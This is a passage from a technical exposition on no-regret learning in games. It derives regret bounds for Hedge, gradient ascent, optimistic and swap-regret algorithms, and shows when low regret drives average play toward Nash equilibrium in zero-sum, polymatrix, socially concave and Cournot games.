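The best action alone contributes enough to the sum that $\Phi_T\ge\eta\max_aU^T(a)-\ln d$. On the other side, Φ grows in round t by exactly $\ln\sum_ax^t(a)e^{\eta u^t(a)}$, because Hedge plays each action in proportion to its weight. Hoeffding's lemma says that this growth is at most $\eta\langle x^t,u^t\rangle+\eta^2/8$, where $\langle x^t,u^t\rangle$ is the player's expected payoff. Adding up the rounds and comparing the two estimates of $\Phi_T$ gives

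$$R\le\frac{\ln d}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8},\qquad\text{so}\quad R\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln d}\quad\text{for}\quad\eta=\sqrt{8\ln d/T}.$$

A small step size makes the player slow to find the good actions, and a large one makes the player overreact to each round.

In the two-by-two game with the bound $3\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, player 1's payoffs span an interval of length 1 and player 2's an interval of length 2, so the bound becomes $5\sqrt{\ln2/(2T)}$. It falls to 1 per cent after about 87,000 rounds, compared with 693,000 under the cruder estimate of Hedge's regret used earlier.

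The best step size for Hedge depends on the number of rounds, T. A player who does not know T in advance can restart Hedge each time the number of rounds doubles, which multiplies the regret bound by at most 3.5.

### Online gradient ascent

Martin Zinkevich's 2003 analysis of online gradient ascent follows the distance from the current strategy $x^t$ to any fixed strategy $x^*$. Let $g^t$ be the gradient in round t, G an upper limit on its length, and L the largest distance between two strategies. Projecting onto a convex set never takes a point further from a member of the set, so

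$$\|x^{t+1}-x^*\|^2\le\|x^t-x^*\|^2-2\eta\langle g^t,x^*-x^t\rangle+\eta^2G^2.$$

If we solve for the inner product and add up the rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and the last:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\langle g^t,x^*-x^t\rangle\le\frac{L^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta TG^2}{2}=LG\sqrt T\quad\text{for}\quad\eta=\frac{L}{G\sqrt T}.$$

With the decreasing step size $\eta_t=L/(G\sqrt t)$, which does not depend on T, the same argument gives $\tfrac32LG\sqrt T$.

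In a finite game, L is √2. Adding the same number to every action's payoff does not change the projection, so we can centre the payoffs at zero and take G to be √d/2. The bound is then $\sqrt{dT/2}$, compared with $\sqrt{T\ln d/2}$ for Hedge. The projection bound is 1.7 times as large for two actions and 12 times as large for a thousand.

The sum on the left is the linearised regret. In a finite game it equals the ordinary regret against $x^*$, because a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. When the strategies are quantities or prices, it is at least as large as the regret, provided each player's payoff is concave in the player's own strategy. Without concavity, a bound on linearised regret does not limit regret. For example, suppose the payoff is $x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1, and the player starts at 0. The gradient there is zero, so the player never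 moves and the linearised regret stays at zero, but playing 1 or −1 would have earned 1 in every round.

### No algorithm beats √T against an adversary

Suppose a fair coin toss in each round determines which of two actions pays 1 and which pays 0. Past rounds contain no information about the next toss, so every algorithm earns T/2 on average over T rounds. The action that turns out better earns T/2 plus half the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, so every algorithm's expected regret is about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$, or 0.40√T. Hedge's upper bound for two actions is 0.59√T.

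If each of d actions has its own coin, the luckiest action is ahead by about $\sqrt{T\ln d/2}$ when d and T are large. This matches Hedge's bound, including the constant.

### Why learners do better against each other

In a fixed game, a player's expected payoffs change only when the other players change their mixed strategies. If all players take small steps, last round's payoffs are therefore a good forecast of this round's. With a perfect forecast, a player would know the payoffs of round t in advance and could play in proportion to $e^{\eta U^t(a)}$. Then Φ would grow by at most $\eta\langle x^t,u^t\rangle$ in each round, without the extra $\eta^2/8$, and regret would never exceed $\ln d/\eta$.

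Optimistic Hedge replaces the unknown payoffs with the latest ones by counting them twice:

$$x^{t+1}(a)\propto\exp\big(\eta\,(U^t(a)+u^t(a))\big).$$

Syrgkanis, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, identified the property that makes such rules fast, and later work refined it. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, give a short proof of the refined version, using the same potential Φ. For η ≤ 1/8,

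$$R\le\frac{\ln d}{\eta}+\frac{2\eta}{3}\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{Var}_{x^t}(u^t-u^{t-1})-\frac{\eta}{3}\sum_{t=1}^T\mathrm{Var}_{x^t}(u^{t-1}).$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_{x^t}(v)$ is the variance of v(a) when a is drawn from $x^t$, and $u^0=0$. The middle term is the regret added by wrong forecasts. The last term is the reduction in regret from having already moved towards the better actions.

With step size η, each strategy moves by order η per round, so payoffs change by order nη. A rough estimate that ignores the last term then bounds regret by $\ln d/\eta$ plus a multiple of $n^2\eta^3T$. Setting η proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ makes both parts grow like $T^{1/4}$. In this way Syrgkanis and colleagues obtained regret of order $\sqrt n\,\ln d\;T^{1/4}$ for each player.

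They also proved something stronger about the sum of the players' regrets. In their version of the inequality, the positive term is η times the squared change in a player's payoffs, and the negative term is 1/(8η) times the squared movement of the player's own strategy. Each player's forecast errors come from the movement of the others. After adding up the inequalities, the positive terms total at most $\eta(n-1)^2$ times the squared movement of all players. With $\eta=1/(\sqrt8\,(n-1))$, the negative terms cancel them completely, which leaves

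$$\sum_iR_i\le\sqrt8\,n(n-1)\ln d\quad\text{at every }T.$$

Smoothness bounds on welfare use only this sum of regrets, so their excess over γ already shrinks like 1/T. A certificate with a separate multiplier for each player needs a bound on each player's regret. A bound on the sum does not provide this, because one player's very negative regret can offset another's large positive regret.

### From polylogarithmic to constant regret

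Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, proved the first bound on individual regret that grows more slowly than any power of T. If all n players use Optimistic Hedge with a step size of at most $1/(Cn\ln^4T)$, then

$$R_i\le\frac{\ln d_i}{\eta}+C'\ln T,$$

where $d_i$ is player i's number of actions, and C and C′ are constants that do not depend on the game. The largest allowed step size gives regret of order $n\ln d_i\ln^4T$. The proof looks beyond the change in payoffs from one round to the next, at the changes in those changes and so on. When all players use the rule, these higher-order differences shrink quickly.

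*Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) proved a regret bound of $n\ln^2d\,\ln T$ for a different rule that varies the step size. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) lowered the bound for plain Optimistic Hedge to $\sqrt n\,\ln d\,\ln T$.

Several rules in 2026 removed T altogether. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, forecast payoffs from the last n + 1 rounds instead of one and obtained regret of order $n^3\ln^2d$. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* goes back to a one-round forecast, and its bound is explicit:

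$$R_i\le96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln d)\quad\text{for every player and every }T.$$

In the two-by-two game, the constant-regret rule keeps the expected number of rounds away from (U, L) below about 1,830, however long play continues. Hedge's bound is 2.94√T rounds, which is smaller until about round 386,000. Hedge guarantees that the expected share of rounds away from (U, L) is at most 1 per cent after 87,000 rounds, while the constant-regret rule needs 183,000. For 0.1 per cent, the constant-regret rule needs 1.8 million rounds and Hedge needs 8.7 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual regret can be much smaller under either rule.

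Plain Optimistic Hedge can also have constant regret. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proves this for any sufficiently small fixed step size, but the proof does not determine how the constant depends on n and d. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues show that the constant can be very large. With two players, a step size of order 1/d gives regret of order d ln d. But with three players, for every step size up to an absolute constant, there is a game in which a player's regret is at least exponential in d. Unless the step size is itself exponentially small, the game can be chosen so that this regret grows in proportion to T.

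Regret can keep growing when payoffs oscillate quickly. Suppose a player's payoffs follow a cosine that advances by an angle ω per round. The variance of the forecast errors is then about 2 − 2cos ω times that of the payoffs. When the cycle is shorter than six rounds, this factor exceeds 1, and the forecasts do more harm than good. In the three-player games, two players fall into a four-round cycle, and the regret of the third, whose payoffs depend on them, keeps growing. Learners with small steps produce only slow cycles by themselves, so the construction needs many actions to double the frequency repeatedly through successive groups of eight.

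*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) avoids the problem with an adaptive step size. Each player slows down as an estimate of that player's regret moves away from zero in either direction. This includes players who are doing very well, because they can tolerate slower learning and their slower movement improves everyone else's forecasts. The bound is $5120\sqrt n\,\ln d$, which has the same order as the bound for multiplicative optimism but a larger constant.

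The factor ln d is necessary. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves that in two-player zero-sum games with d actions each, no deterministic pair of learning rules can keep the larger regret below the order of min{T, ln d} in every game. It is an open question whether the factor √n is necessary.

Unlike Hedge's √T bound, all these fast rates require every player to use the prescribed rule, as Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024) emphasise in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*. A player who worries that the others may not use it can add a safeguard that cuts the step size when payoffs don't behave as they would if everyone did. With this safeguard, the regret of multiplicative optimism against any opponents is at most the constant above plus $21\sqrt{T(2+\ln d)}$.

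### The price of low swap regret

A certificate with multipliers on replacements, such as the one that rules out dominated actions, needs low swap regret. Blum and Mansour showed in 2007 how to get it from any algorithm with low external regret. The player runs d copies of the algorithm, one for each action. In round t, copy a recommends a mixed strategy $q_a^t$ to use in place of action a. Let $Q^t$ be the matrix with these recommendations as rows. The player plays the strategy that satisfies

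$$x^t=x^tQ^t,$$

which is a stationary distribution of the Markov chain with transition matrix $Q^t$, the same device as in Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof. If copy 1 recommends (0.9, 0.1) and copy 2 recommends (0.3, 0.7), for example, the player plays (0.75, 0.25). The player then gives copy a the payoffs $x^t(a)u^t$, scaled by how often the player used action a.

Because following all the recommendations leaves $x^t$ unchanged, the payoffs credited to the copies add up to the player's own payoff. Swap regret therefore equals the sum of the copies' external regrets:

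$$S=\sum_a\max_b\sum_{t=1}^Tx^t(a)\big(u^t(b)-\langle q_a^t,u^t\rangle\big).$$

Suppose every copy uses Hedge with the same η, a version that *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) writes out in full. The payoffs of copy a in round t span an interval of length at most $x^t(a)$, so its regret is at most $\ln d/\eta+(\eta/8)\sum_tx^t(a)^2$. For each round, the squares add up to at most 1 over the copies. Hence

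$$S\le\frac{d\ln d}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\,dT\ln d}$$

for the best η. Getting swap regret down to ε per round takes d times as many rounds as getting external regret down to ε. With 100 actions and ε = 0.01, this is 2.3 million rounds instead of 23,000. The player also has to compute a stationary distribution in every round.

The number of rounds needed also depends on the certificate constant, the factor that multiplies regret in the bound. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) uses a dual solution to bound revenue when bids are multiples of 1/k. In its bound, this factor is of order k². Since swap regret per round is of order √(k/T) after T rounds, reducing the regret term to ε takes on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds.

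### Very large action sets

In poker, an action of the whole game is a complete plan for every hand, so the number of actions d is extremely large. For such games, *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) and *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein) give reductions that avoid the factor d.

The method runs learners on k levels and plays the average of their recommendations. Suppose a learner needs M rounds to reduce its external regret to ε per round. The learner at the lowest level updates every round, the one above it every M rounds, the next every M² rounds and so on. Whenever a learner updates, the one below it restarts. Take any rule for replacing actions and apply it to one level's recommendation. While that recommendation stays fixed, the result is also a fixed strategy, so the learner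 one level below earns at least as much over the same rounds, up to ε per round. Replacing actions at one level therefore gains at most ε plus the difference in payoff between two neighbouring levels. These differences cancel when we add up the levels, and averaging over the k levels leaves a swap regret of at most ε + 1/k per round.

This method needs $M^k$ rounds, where M is of order $\ln d/\varepsilon^2$. The number depends on d only through its logarithm, but the exponent k grows as ε shrinks. For 100 actions and a swap regret of 0.1 per round, the Blum–Mansour reduction takes 23,000 rounds, whereas this method takes about 10⁴⁷ even with the best choice of k. Certificates require even more rounds, because a bound with a constant of 100 needs a regret 100 times smaller than the final error, which multiplies the exponent by about 100. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that, against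 an adversary, the number of rounds must grow either almost in proportion to d or exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

### Fast swap regret among learners

Optimism helps with swap regret too, but a tiny change in one copy's recommendation can greatly change the stationary distribution, which is the strategy the player uses. This makes the other players' forecasts badly wrong. For example, suppose copy 1 recommends action 2 with probability 0.001 and copy 2 recommends action 1 with the same probability. The player then plays (0.5, 0.5). If copy 1 raises its probability to 0.003, the player moves to (0.25, 0.75).

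*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021) reduced swap regret to a power of ln T. The best previous rate for approaching the correlated equilibria was $T^{-3/4}$. *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $O(\log T)$ Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022) simplified the analysis and reached ln T. Its copies of the learning algorithm use a logarithmic penalty that limits each probability to a small percentage change per round, and small percentage changes in the copies' recommendations change the stationary distribution only slightly. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) gives the full bound as order $n\,d^{5/2}\ln T$.

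Two results from 2026 go further. Taira Tsuchiya's bound, which Abbadi and colleagues cite, is of order $n\,d^2\sqrt{\ln d\,\ln T}$. Tung Mai then removed the dependence on T, leaving a bound that is polynomial in n and d, according to Pollatos and Marchesi (2026) in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*. A polynomial in d still grows much faster than the ln d in bounds on external regret.

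### What noisy or partial feedback costs

The proofs of the fast rates assume that after each round a player learns the exact expected payoff of every action against the others' mixed strategies. This is realistic when programs play a known game against copies of themselves. In a market, a player can at best see the others' actions and work out what each alternative would have earned against those actions.

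Hedge's bound holds for any sequence of payoffs, including payoffs computed from the drawn actions. The regret of the actions that players draw can exceed the expected regret by chance, but only by an amount of order √T. For swap regret, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) bounds this excess by $\sqrt{8T(d\ln d+\ln(2/\delta))}$ with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The d ln d term comes from requiring the bound to hold for all $d^d$ replacement rules at once.

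Optimistic rules lose their advantage when players see only their payoffs against drawn actions. These payoffs fluctuate from round to round even if the mixed strategies hardly change, so the forecast errors in the regret inequality can add up to a multiple of T. The middle term is then of order ηT, and the best η again gives regret of order √T. Abbadi and colleagues note that without exact payoff vectors, known lower bounds rule out constant regret except in very special cases.

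Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the payoff of the action played. The usual remedy is to estimate the missing information. Let the loss of an action be 1 minus its payoff. The player divides the observed loss by the probability of the action played, records zero for all the others, and runs Hedge on these estimates. They are correct on average, but their squares, weighted by the probabilities of play, can average d instead of 1. The potential argument then gives an expected regret of at most

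$$\frac{\ln d}{\eta}+\frac{\eta Td}{2}=\sqrt{2dT\ln d}$$

for the best η, so the number of rounds needed grows by a factor of order d. The bound holds for the expected gain from each fixed action, which is all that a certificate needs to bound the expected average of c. Gradient ascent behaves similarly. Its bound survives in expectation if the gradient estimates are correct on average and G² limits their mean squared length.

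For swap regret under bandit feedback, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues report that about $d^2\ln d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds suffice with older reductions, while the best lower bound was $d\ln d/\varepsilon^2$. Their multi-level method closes most of this gap when ε is constant.

The table gives the order of regret per round after T rounds. "All actions" means that the player learns the payoff every action would have given, and "exact" means that these payoffs are expected values over the other players' mixed strategies.

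| Equilibrium | Feedback | Algorithm | Regret per round | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | All actions | Hedge | $\sqrt{\ln d/T}$ | None on the other players |
| CCE | Gradient of own payoff | Online gradient ascent | $LG/\sqrt T$, or $\sqrt{d/T}$ in finite games | Payoff concave in own strategy |
| CCE | Own payoff only | Hedge with estimated losses | $\sqrt{d\ln d/T}$ | Holds in expectation |
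| CCE | All actions, exact | Optimistic Hedge | $\sqrt n\,\ln d\,\ln T/T$ | All players use it, with a step size suited to T |
| CCE | All actions, exact | Multiplicative optimism, or Optimistic Hedge with cautious step sizes | $\sqrt n\,\ln d/T$ | All players use the same rule |
| CE | All actions | Blum–Mansour with Hedge | $\sqrt{d\ln d/T}$ | None on the other players |
| CE | All actions | Multi-level reduction | $\ln\ln(dT)/\ln T$ | Useful only for very large d |
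| CE | Own payoff only | Blum–Mansour type | $d\sqrt{\ln d/T}$ | None on the other players |
| CE | All actions, exact | Blum–Mansour with optimistic copies and a logarithmic penalty | $n\,d^{5/2}\ln T/T$ | All players use it |
| CE | All actions, exact | Mai's rule | polynomial in n and d, divided by T | All players use it |

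## In which games does low regret force average play towards a Nash equilibrium?

Two drivers who take turns daring in Chicken have negative regret, but their average strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. A driver facing someone who yields half the time does best by always yielding. *Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) cites a theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell that no process in which each player adjusts without using the others' payoffs leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

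In some classes of games, low regret is enough to force average play towards a Nash equilibrium, because there are certificates with γ = 0 for the distance to equilibrium or for a closely related quantity. We write $\bar x_i=\frac1T\sum_tx_i^t$ for player i's average strategy and $\bar x$ for the profile of these averages. Unlike $\sigma_T$, $\bar x$ does not include the correlation between players.

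### Two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, $u_2=-u_1$. The duality gap of the average strategies is

$$\max_{b_1}u_1(b_1,\bar x_2)+\max_{b_2}u_2(\bar x_1,b_2).$$

The players' payoffs at $\bar x$ add up to zero, so the gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best reply. The gap is zero exactly when $\bar x$ is a Nash equilibrium.

For any pair of actions $b_1$ and $b_2$, and at every profile a,

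$$u_1(b_1,a_2)+u_2(a_1,b_2)=\big(u_1(b_1,a_2)-u_1(a)\big)+\big(u_2(a_1,b_2)-u_2(a)\big),$$

because $u_1(a)+u_2(a)=0$. This is a certificate with γ = 0 and a multiplier of 1 on each of the two deviations. Each term on the left depends on only one player's action, so its average over $\sigma_T$ is its value at the average strategies. With the best choice of $b_1$ and $b_2$, we get

$$\text{duality gap of }\bar x=\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}.$$

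The gap is a maximum over pairs of actions, so bounding it takes one certificate per pair, all with the same constant of 2. The gap depends on the regrets only through their sum, so the previous section's bound on that sum applies. If both players use Optimistic Hedge with d actions and payoffs in an interval of length 1, the gap is at most 5.7 ln d/T. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) states the general rule that the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks at the rate of total regret divided by T.

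*Learning and Correlated Equilibria* (Hoefer, 2019) derives a guarantee for a single learner. Let $v$ be the payoff that player 1 can secure against any opponent. Some fixed action would have earned player 1 at least $v$ per round against the opponent's average strategy, so if player 1's average regret is at most $\varepsilon_1$, player 1 earns at least $v-\varepsilon_1$ per round, however the opponent plays. If player 2's average regret is also low, at most $\varepsilon_2$, player 1 earns at most $v+\varepsilon_2$ per round.

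In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the players' average probabilities of heads are $1/2+p_1$ and $1/2+p_2$, the duality gap is $2|p_1|+2|p_2|$. After 10,000 rounds of Hedge, the gap is at most 0.024, so $|p_1|+|p_2|$ is at most 0.012. In other games, play can be far from equilibrium even when the gap is small. For example, the two buttons that pay 1 and 0.99 become a zero-sum game if we add an opponent with only one action. Always pressing the 0.99 button gives a gap of 0.01, but the only equilibrium is to always press the other button.

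The strategies played from round to round need not settle down, even when both players have vanishing regret. Hoefer describes a pair of algorithms for matching pennies in which player 1 changes sides in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds, so play cycles through all four profiles forever. If either player departs from the pattern, the other switches to a standard low-regret algorithm. Both algorithms therefore have vanishing regret against any opponent.

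Average play can also stay correlated. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a tie pays 0, suppose both players choose rock, then both choose paper, then both choose scissors, and they keep repeating this cycle. Every round is a tie, and any fixed action would also have earned 0 on average. The players therefore have no regret, and their average strategies are the equilibrium strategies. But $\sigma_T$ puts all its weight on ties, while independent players using those strategies would tie only a third of the time.

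The certificate also works when the payoffs almost cancel. If $u_1+u_2$ is never further than δ from zero and each player's regret per round is at most ε, the average strategies form a 2(ε + δ)-Nash equilibrium, as *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* shows. Rescaled payoffs are no obstacle either. Suppose $u_1=\alpha w+f$ and $u_2=-\beta w+g$, where w is any function of both actions, f depends only on player 2's action, g only on player 1's, and α and β are positive. The terms f and g drop out of every deviation gain, and the multipliers 1/α and 1/β bound the gap of the zero-sum game with payoffs w and −w by

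$$\frac{R_1}{\alpha T}+\frac{R_2}{\beta T}.$$

Moulin and Vial called games that are equivalent to a zero-sum game in this sense strategically zero-sum.

### Zero-sum games on networks

With three players, zero total payoff is not enough for low regret to force average play towards a Nash equilibrium. If we add a passive third player to Chicken whose payoff makes the total zero, the drivers' incentives stay the same, so taking turns causes the same problem.

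In *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016) identify a class of many-player games in which the argument still holds. In a polymatrix game, the players are the nodes of a network. Each player chooses one action, plays it in a two-player game with each neighbour, and earns the sum of the payoffs. The whole game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero for every combination of actions, although the individual two-player games need not be zero-sum.

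One of their examples has evaders who each pick an exit and inspectors who each watch one of the exits in their own area. If an inspector is watching an evader's exit, that inspector earns 1, and otherwise the evader earns 1, so the payoffs always sum to the number of evaders. A game with a constant total can be treated as zero-sum, because subtracting the constant from one player's payoff changes no incentives.

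Player i's payoff from a fixed action $b_i$ is a sum over neighbours, so its average over the T rounds depends only on the neighbours' average strategies. Hence

$$\frac{R_i}{T}=\max_{b_i}u_i(b_i,\bar x_{-i})-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Tu_i(x^t).$$

When we add up the players, the last terms cancel, and so do the payoffs at $\bar x$:

$$\sum_i\max_{b_i}\Big(u_i(b_i,\bar x_{-i})-u_i(\bar x)\Big)=\frac{\sum_iR_i}{T}.$$

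No term on the left is negative, so no player can gain more than $\sum_iR_i/T$ by deviating from $\bar x$. The first step fails in the extended Chicken game because the passive player's payoff depends on the combination of the drivers' actions.

Cai and colleagues prove the exact version of this result, for CCEs, with a linear programme. It chooses a mixed strategy $y_i$ and a number $w_i$ for each player to minimise $\sum_iw_i$, subject to $w_i\ge u_i(b_i,y_{-i})$ for every action $b_i$. The minimum is zero, and the strategies that attain it are exactly the Nash equilibria. The learners' average strategies, with $w_i$ equal to player i's average payoff plus $R_i/T$, satisfy all the constraints and give a total of $\sum_iR_i/T$, so they are nearly optimal when regret is low. Linear programming duality also gives a proof that the minimum is zero without using Nash's theorem that an equilibrium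 exists, much as Hart and Schmeidler prove that correlated equilibria exist.

Low regret doesn't determine what each player earns in these games. In an example by Cai and colleagues, player a can only choose heads, and players b and c choose heads or tails. Player a wins 1 from b if their coins match and pays b 1 otherwise, and b wins 1 from c or pays c 1 by the same rule. If c always plays heads, b earns 0 whichever side it plays. When b always plays tails, a, b and c earn −1, 0 and 1, and when b plays each side half the time, all three earn 0. Both are Nash equilibria, so the earnings of a and c depend on a choice that makes no difference to b.

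In all these games the players' regrets add up to at least zero, as the last identity shows. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) lists classes with this property, including polymatrix games whose edges are strategically zero-sum. The property also improves the bounds on each player's own regret. Adding up the optimistic regret inequalities with a slightly smaller step size than before leaves a negative multiple of the players' total squared movement. Since the regrets add up to at least zero, the total squared movement stays below a constant however long the game lasts. Each player's forecast errors come from the others' movement, so each player's regret stays below a constant too.

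### Socially concave games

The network argument needs only that certain averages over time be at least as large as the corresponding values at the average strategies. This holds for some games in which strategies are quantities or bids. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009), in *On the convergence of regret minimization dynamics in concave games*, call a game socially concave if it has two properties:

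- There are positive weights $\lambda_i$, adding up to 1, for which $\sum_i\lambda_iu_i(x)$ is a concave function of the whole profile x.
- Each player's payoff is a convex function of the other players' strategies.

The weights serve as multipliers. For fixed strategies $b_i$, the function

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\Big(u_i(b_i,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\Big)$$

is convex in x, because it is a sum of convex functions minus a concave one. By Jensen's inequality, its value at $\bar x$ is at most its average over the rounds, which is at most $\sum_i\lambda_iR_i/T$. To isolate player i, let every other player "deviate" to their own average strategy, which contributes nothing at $\bar x$. Then

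$$u_i(b_i,\bar x_{-i})-u_i(\bar x)\le\frac1{\lambda_i}\sum_j\frac{\lambda_jR_j}{T}.$$

So $\bar x$ is an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε is $\sum_j\lambda_jR_j/T$ divided by the smallest weight. Nadav's thesis, which contains the full proof, shows that the same right-hand side bounds the difference between player i's average payoff and $u_i(\bar x)$. Zero-sum polymatrix games are the special case where the weights are equal and the convex function is linear in the mixed strategies.

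The weights can differ a lot between players. For example, if bidders share a communication link in proportion to their bids, and bidder $i$ values the whole link at $\alpha_i$, then bidder $i$'s payoff is $\alpha_i$ times its share, minus its bid. The shares add up to 1, so weights proportional to $1/\alpha_i$ make the weighted sum of payoffs linear in the bids. For two bidders with values 1 and 4, the weights are 4/5 and 1/5. At the average bids, the first bidder can gain at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2/4$ by changing its bid, and the second at most $4\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$.

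Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output sets the price, is socially concave if the price falls linearly with output and costs are convex. Nadav notes that outputs in such a market fail to converge when four or more firms always respond optimally to each other's last outputs. But if the firms have low regret, their average outputs converge to equilibrium however many firms there are.

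*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano et al., 2024) uses the theorem to choose a ranking rule for a search engine. Each publisher chooses a document, represented as a point in space, and loses payoff for moving it away from the original version. The search engine gives publishers exposure in proportion to g(distance between document and query), where g is a decreasing function. Exposures add up to 1, so the first property holds with equal weights. The second property holds in every game of this kind if and only if g is concave. If the platform picks a concave g, the publishers' average documents therefore form an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε equal to their total regret per round.

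### Strongly monotone games

The bounds so far limit how much anyone could gain by deviating from $\bar x$. To bound the distance from equilibrium in a typical round, we need a target such as $\|x-x^*\|^2$, where $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium. Duvocelle and colleagues call a game strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0 and all profiles x and x′,

$$\sum_i\big\langle\nabla_iu_i(x')-\nabla_iu_i(x),\,x_i'-x_i\big\rangle\le-\mu\|x'-x\|^2.$$

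The condition is a many-player version of strong concavity. At a Nash equilibrium no player can gain from a small move, so $\sum_i\langle\nabla_iu_i(x^*),x_i-x_i^*\rangle\le0$ for every x. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, build their analysis of learning agents in markets on this inequality. If we put x′ = x* in the definition and use the inequality, we get

$$\sum_i\langle\nabla_iu_i(x),x_i^*-x_i\rangle\ge\mu\|x-x^*\|^2.$$

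This is a certificate with γ = 0 and a multiplier of 1/μ for each player, but the gains on the left are linearised. They measure what a player would gain from moving to $x_i^*$ if the payoff continued along its current slope. Write $\tilde R_i$ for player i's linearised regret. Averaging over the rounds gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\|x^t-x^*\|^2\le\frac{\sum_i\tilde R_i}{\mu T}.$$

If every player uses online gradient ascent, whose linearised regret is at most $LG\sqrt T$, the mean squared distance from equilibrium is at most $nLG/(\mu\sqrt T)$.

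If μ = 0, the game is merely monotone and the certificate gives no bound on the distance. Matching pennies is an example. The average strategy still comes close to satisfying the equilibrium conditions, though. Let ε be the total linearised regret per round. By monotonicity, replacing the gradient at $x^t$ with the gradient at any fixed profile y can only lower the linearised gain from moving to y, so

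$$\sum_i\langle\nabla_iu_i(y),y_i-\bar x_i\rangle\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }y.$$

With ε = 0 this is the Minty variational inequality. *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) shows that in a monotone population game its solutions are exactly the equilibria. When ε is positive, we can choose y close to $\bar x$ to bound how much a player can gain by deviating from $\bar x$. The gain is at most $2D\sqrt{\ell\varepsilon}$ if payoffs are concave in each player's own strategy, the gradients change by at most ℓ times the distance moved, any two profiles are at most D apart, and ε is below $\ell D^2$. A regret per round of order $1/\sqrt T$ therefore gives a bound of order $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ in a socially concave game.

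Every socially concave game is monotone after we multiply each player's gradient by that player's weight $\lambda_i$. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) states a strict version of this result, that games in a class studied by Arrow and Hurwicz satisfy a weighted condition Rosen introduced in 1965 to prove that an equilibrium is unique.

### The Cournot duopoly

Two firms produce quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 at no cost and sell at a price of $1-x_1-x_2$, so

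$$u_i(x)=x_i(1-x_1-x_2).$$

In the only Nash equilibrium, each produces 1/3. The game is both socially concave and strongly monotone, so it shows what each kind of regret can prove. Let $d_i=x_i-1/3$ be firm i's deviation from equilibrium output. Firm 1's profit is then

$$u_1=\tfrac19-\tfrac13d_2-d_1^2-d_1d_2.$$

If firm 1 had produced 1/3 instead, its profit would have been $\frac19-\frac13d_2$, which is $d_1^2+d_1d_2$ more than it earned. The two firms' gains from producing 1/3 add up to $(d_1+d_2)^2$. This identity is a certificate for total output with γ = 0 and multipliers of 1.

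A different deviation proves more. Let $m_i$ be the mean of $d_i$ over the T rounds. Against a rival whose mean output is $1/3+m_2$, the best fixed output for firm 1 is $1/3-m_2/2$, which earns $m_2^2/4$ more per round than always producing 1/3. With the same adjustment for firm 2,

$$\mathbb E(d_1+d_2)^2+\frac{m_1^2+m_2^2}{4}\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2.$$

For example, if $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2=0.0004$, total output differs from 2/3 by at most 0.02 in root mean square, and each firm's mean output is within 0.04 of 1/3. Low external regret therefore brings the market price and both firms' average outputs close to their equilibrium values.

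Low regret doesn't bring each firm's output close to 1/3 in individual rounds. Suppose the firms' deviations from 1/3, $(d_1,d_2)$, are (δ, −δ) in half of the rounds and (−δ, δ) in the other half. Total output is always 2/3, each firm's average profit is 1/9, and no fixed output would have done better against a rival whose mean output is 1/3. This is a CCE for every δ up to 1/3, so no certificate based on external regret can rule out even the case δ = 1/3, where the firms take turns supplying the whole market.

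With linearised regret, the calculation changes. The slope of firm 1's profit is $1-2x_1-x_2=-2d_1-d_2$, so the linearised gain from moving to 1/3 is $2d_1^2+d_1d_2$. This is larger than the ordinary gain by $d_1^2$. Adding the two firms' linearised gains gives

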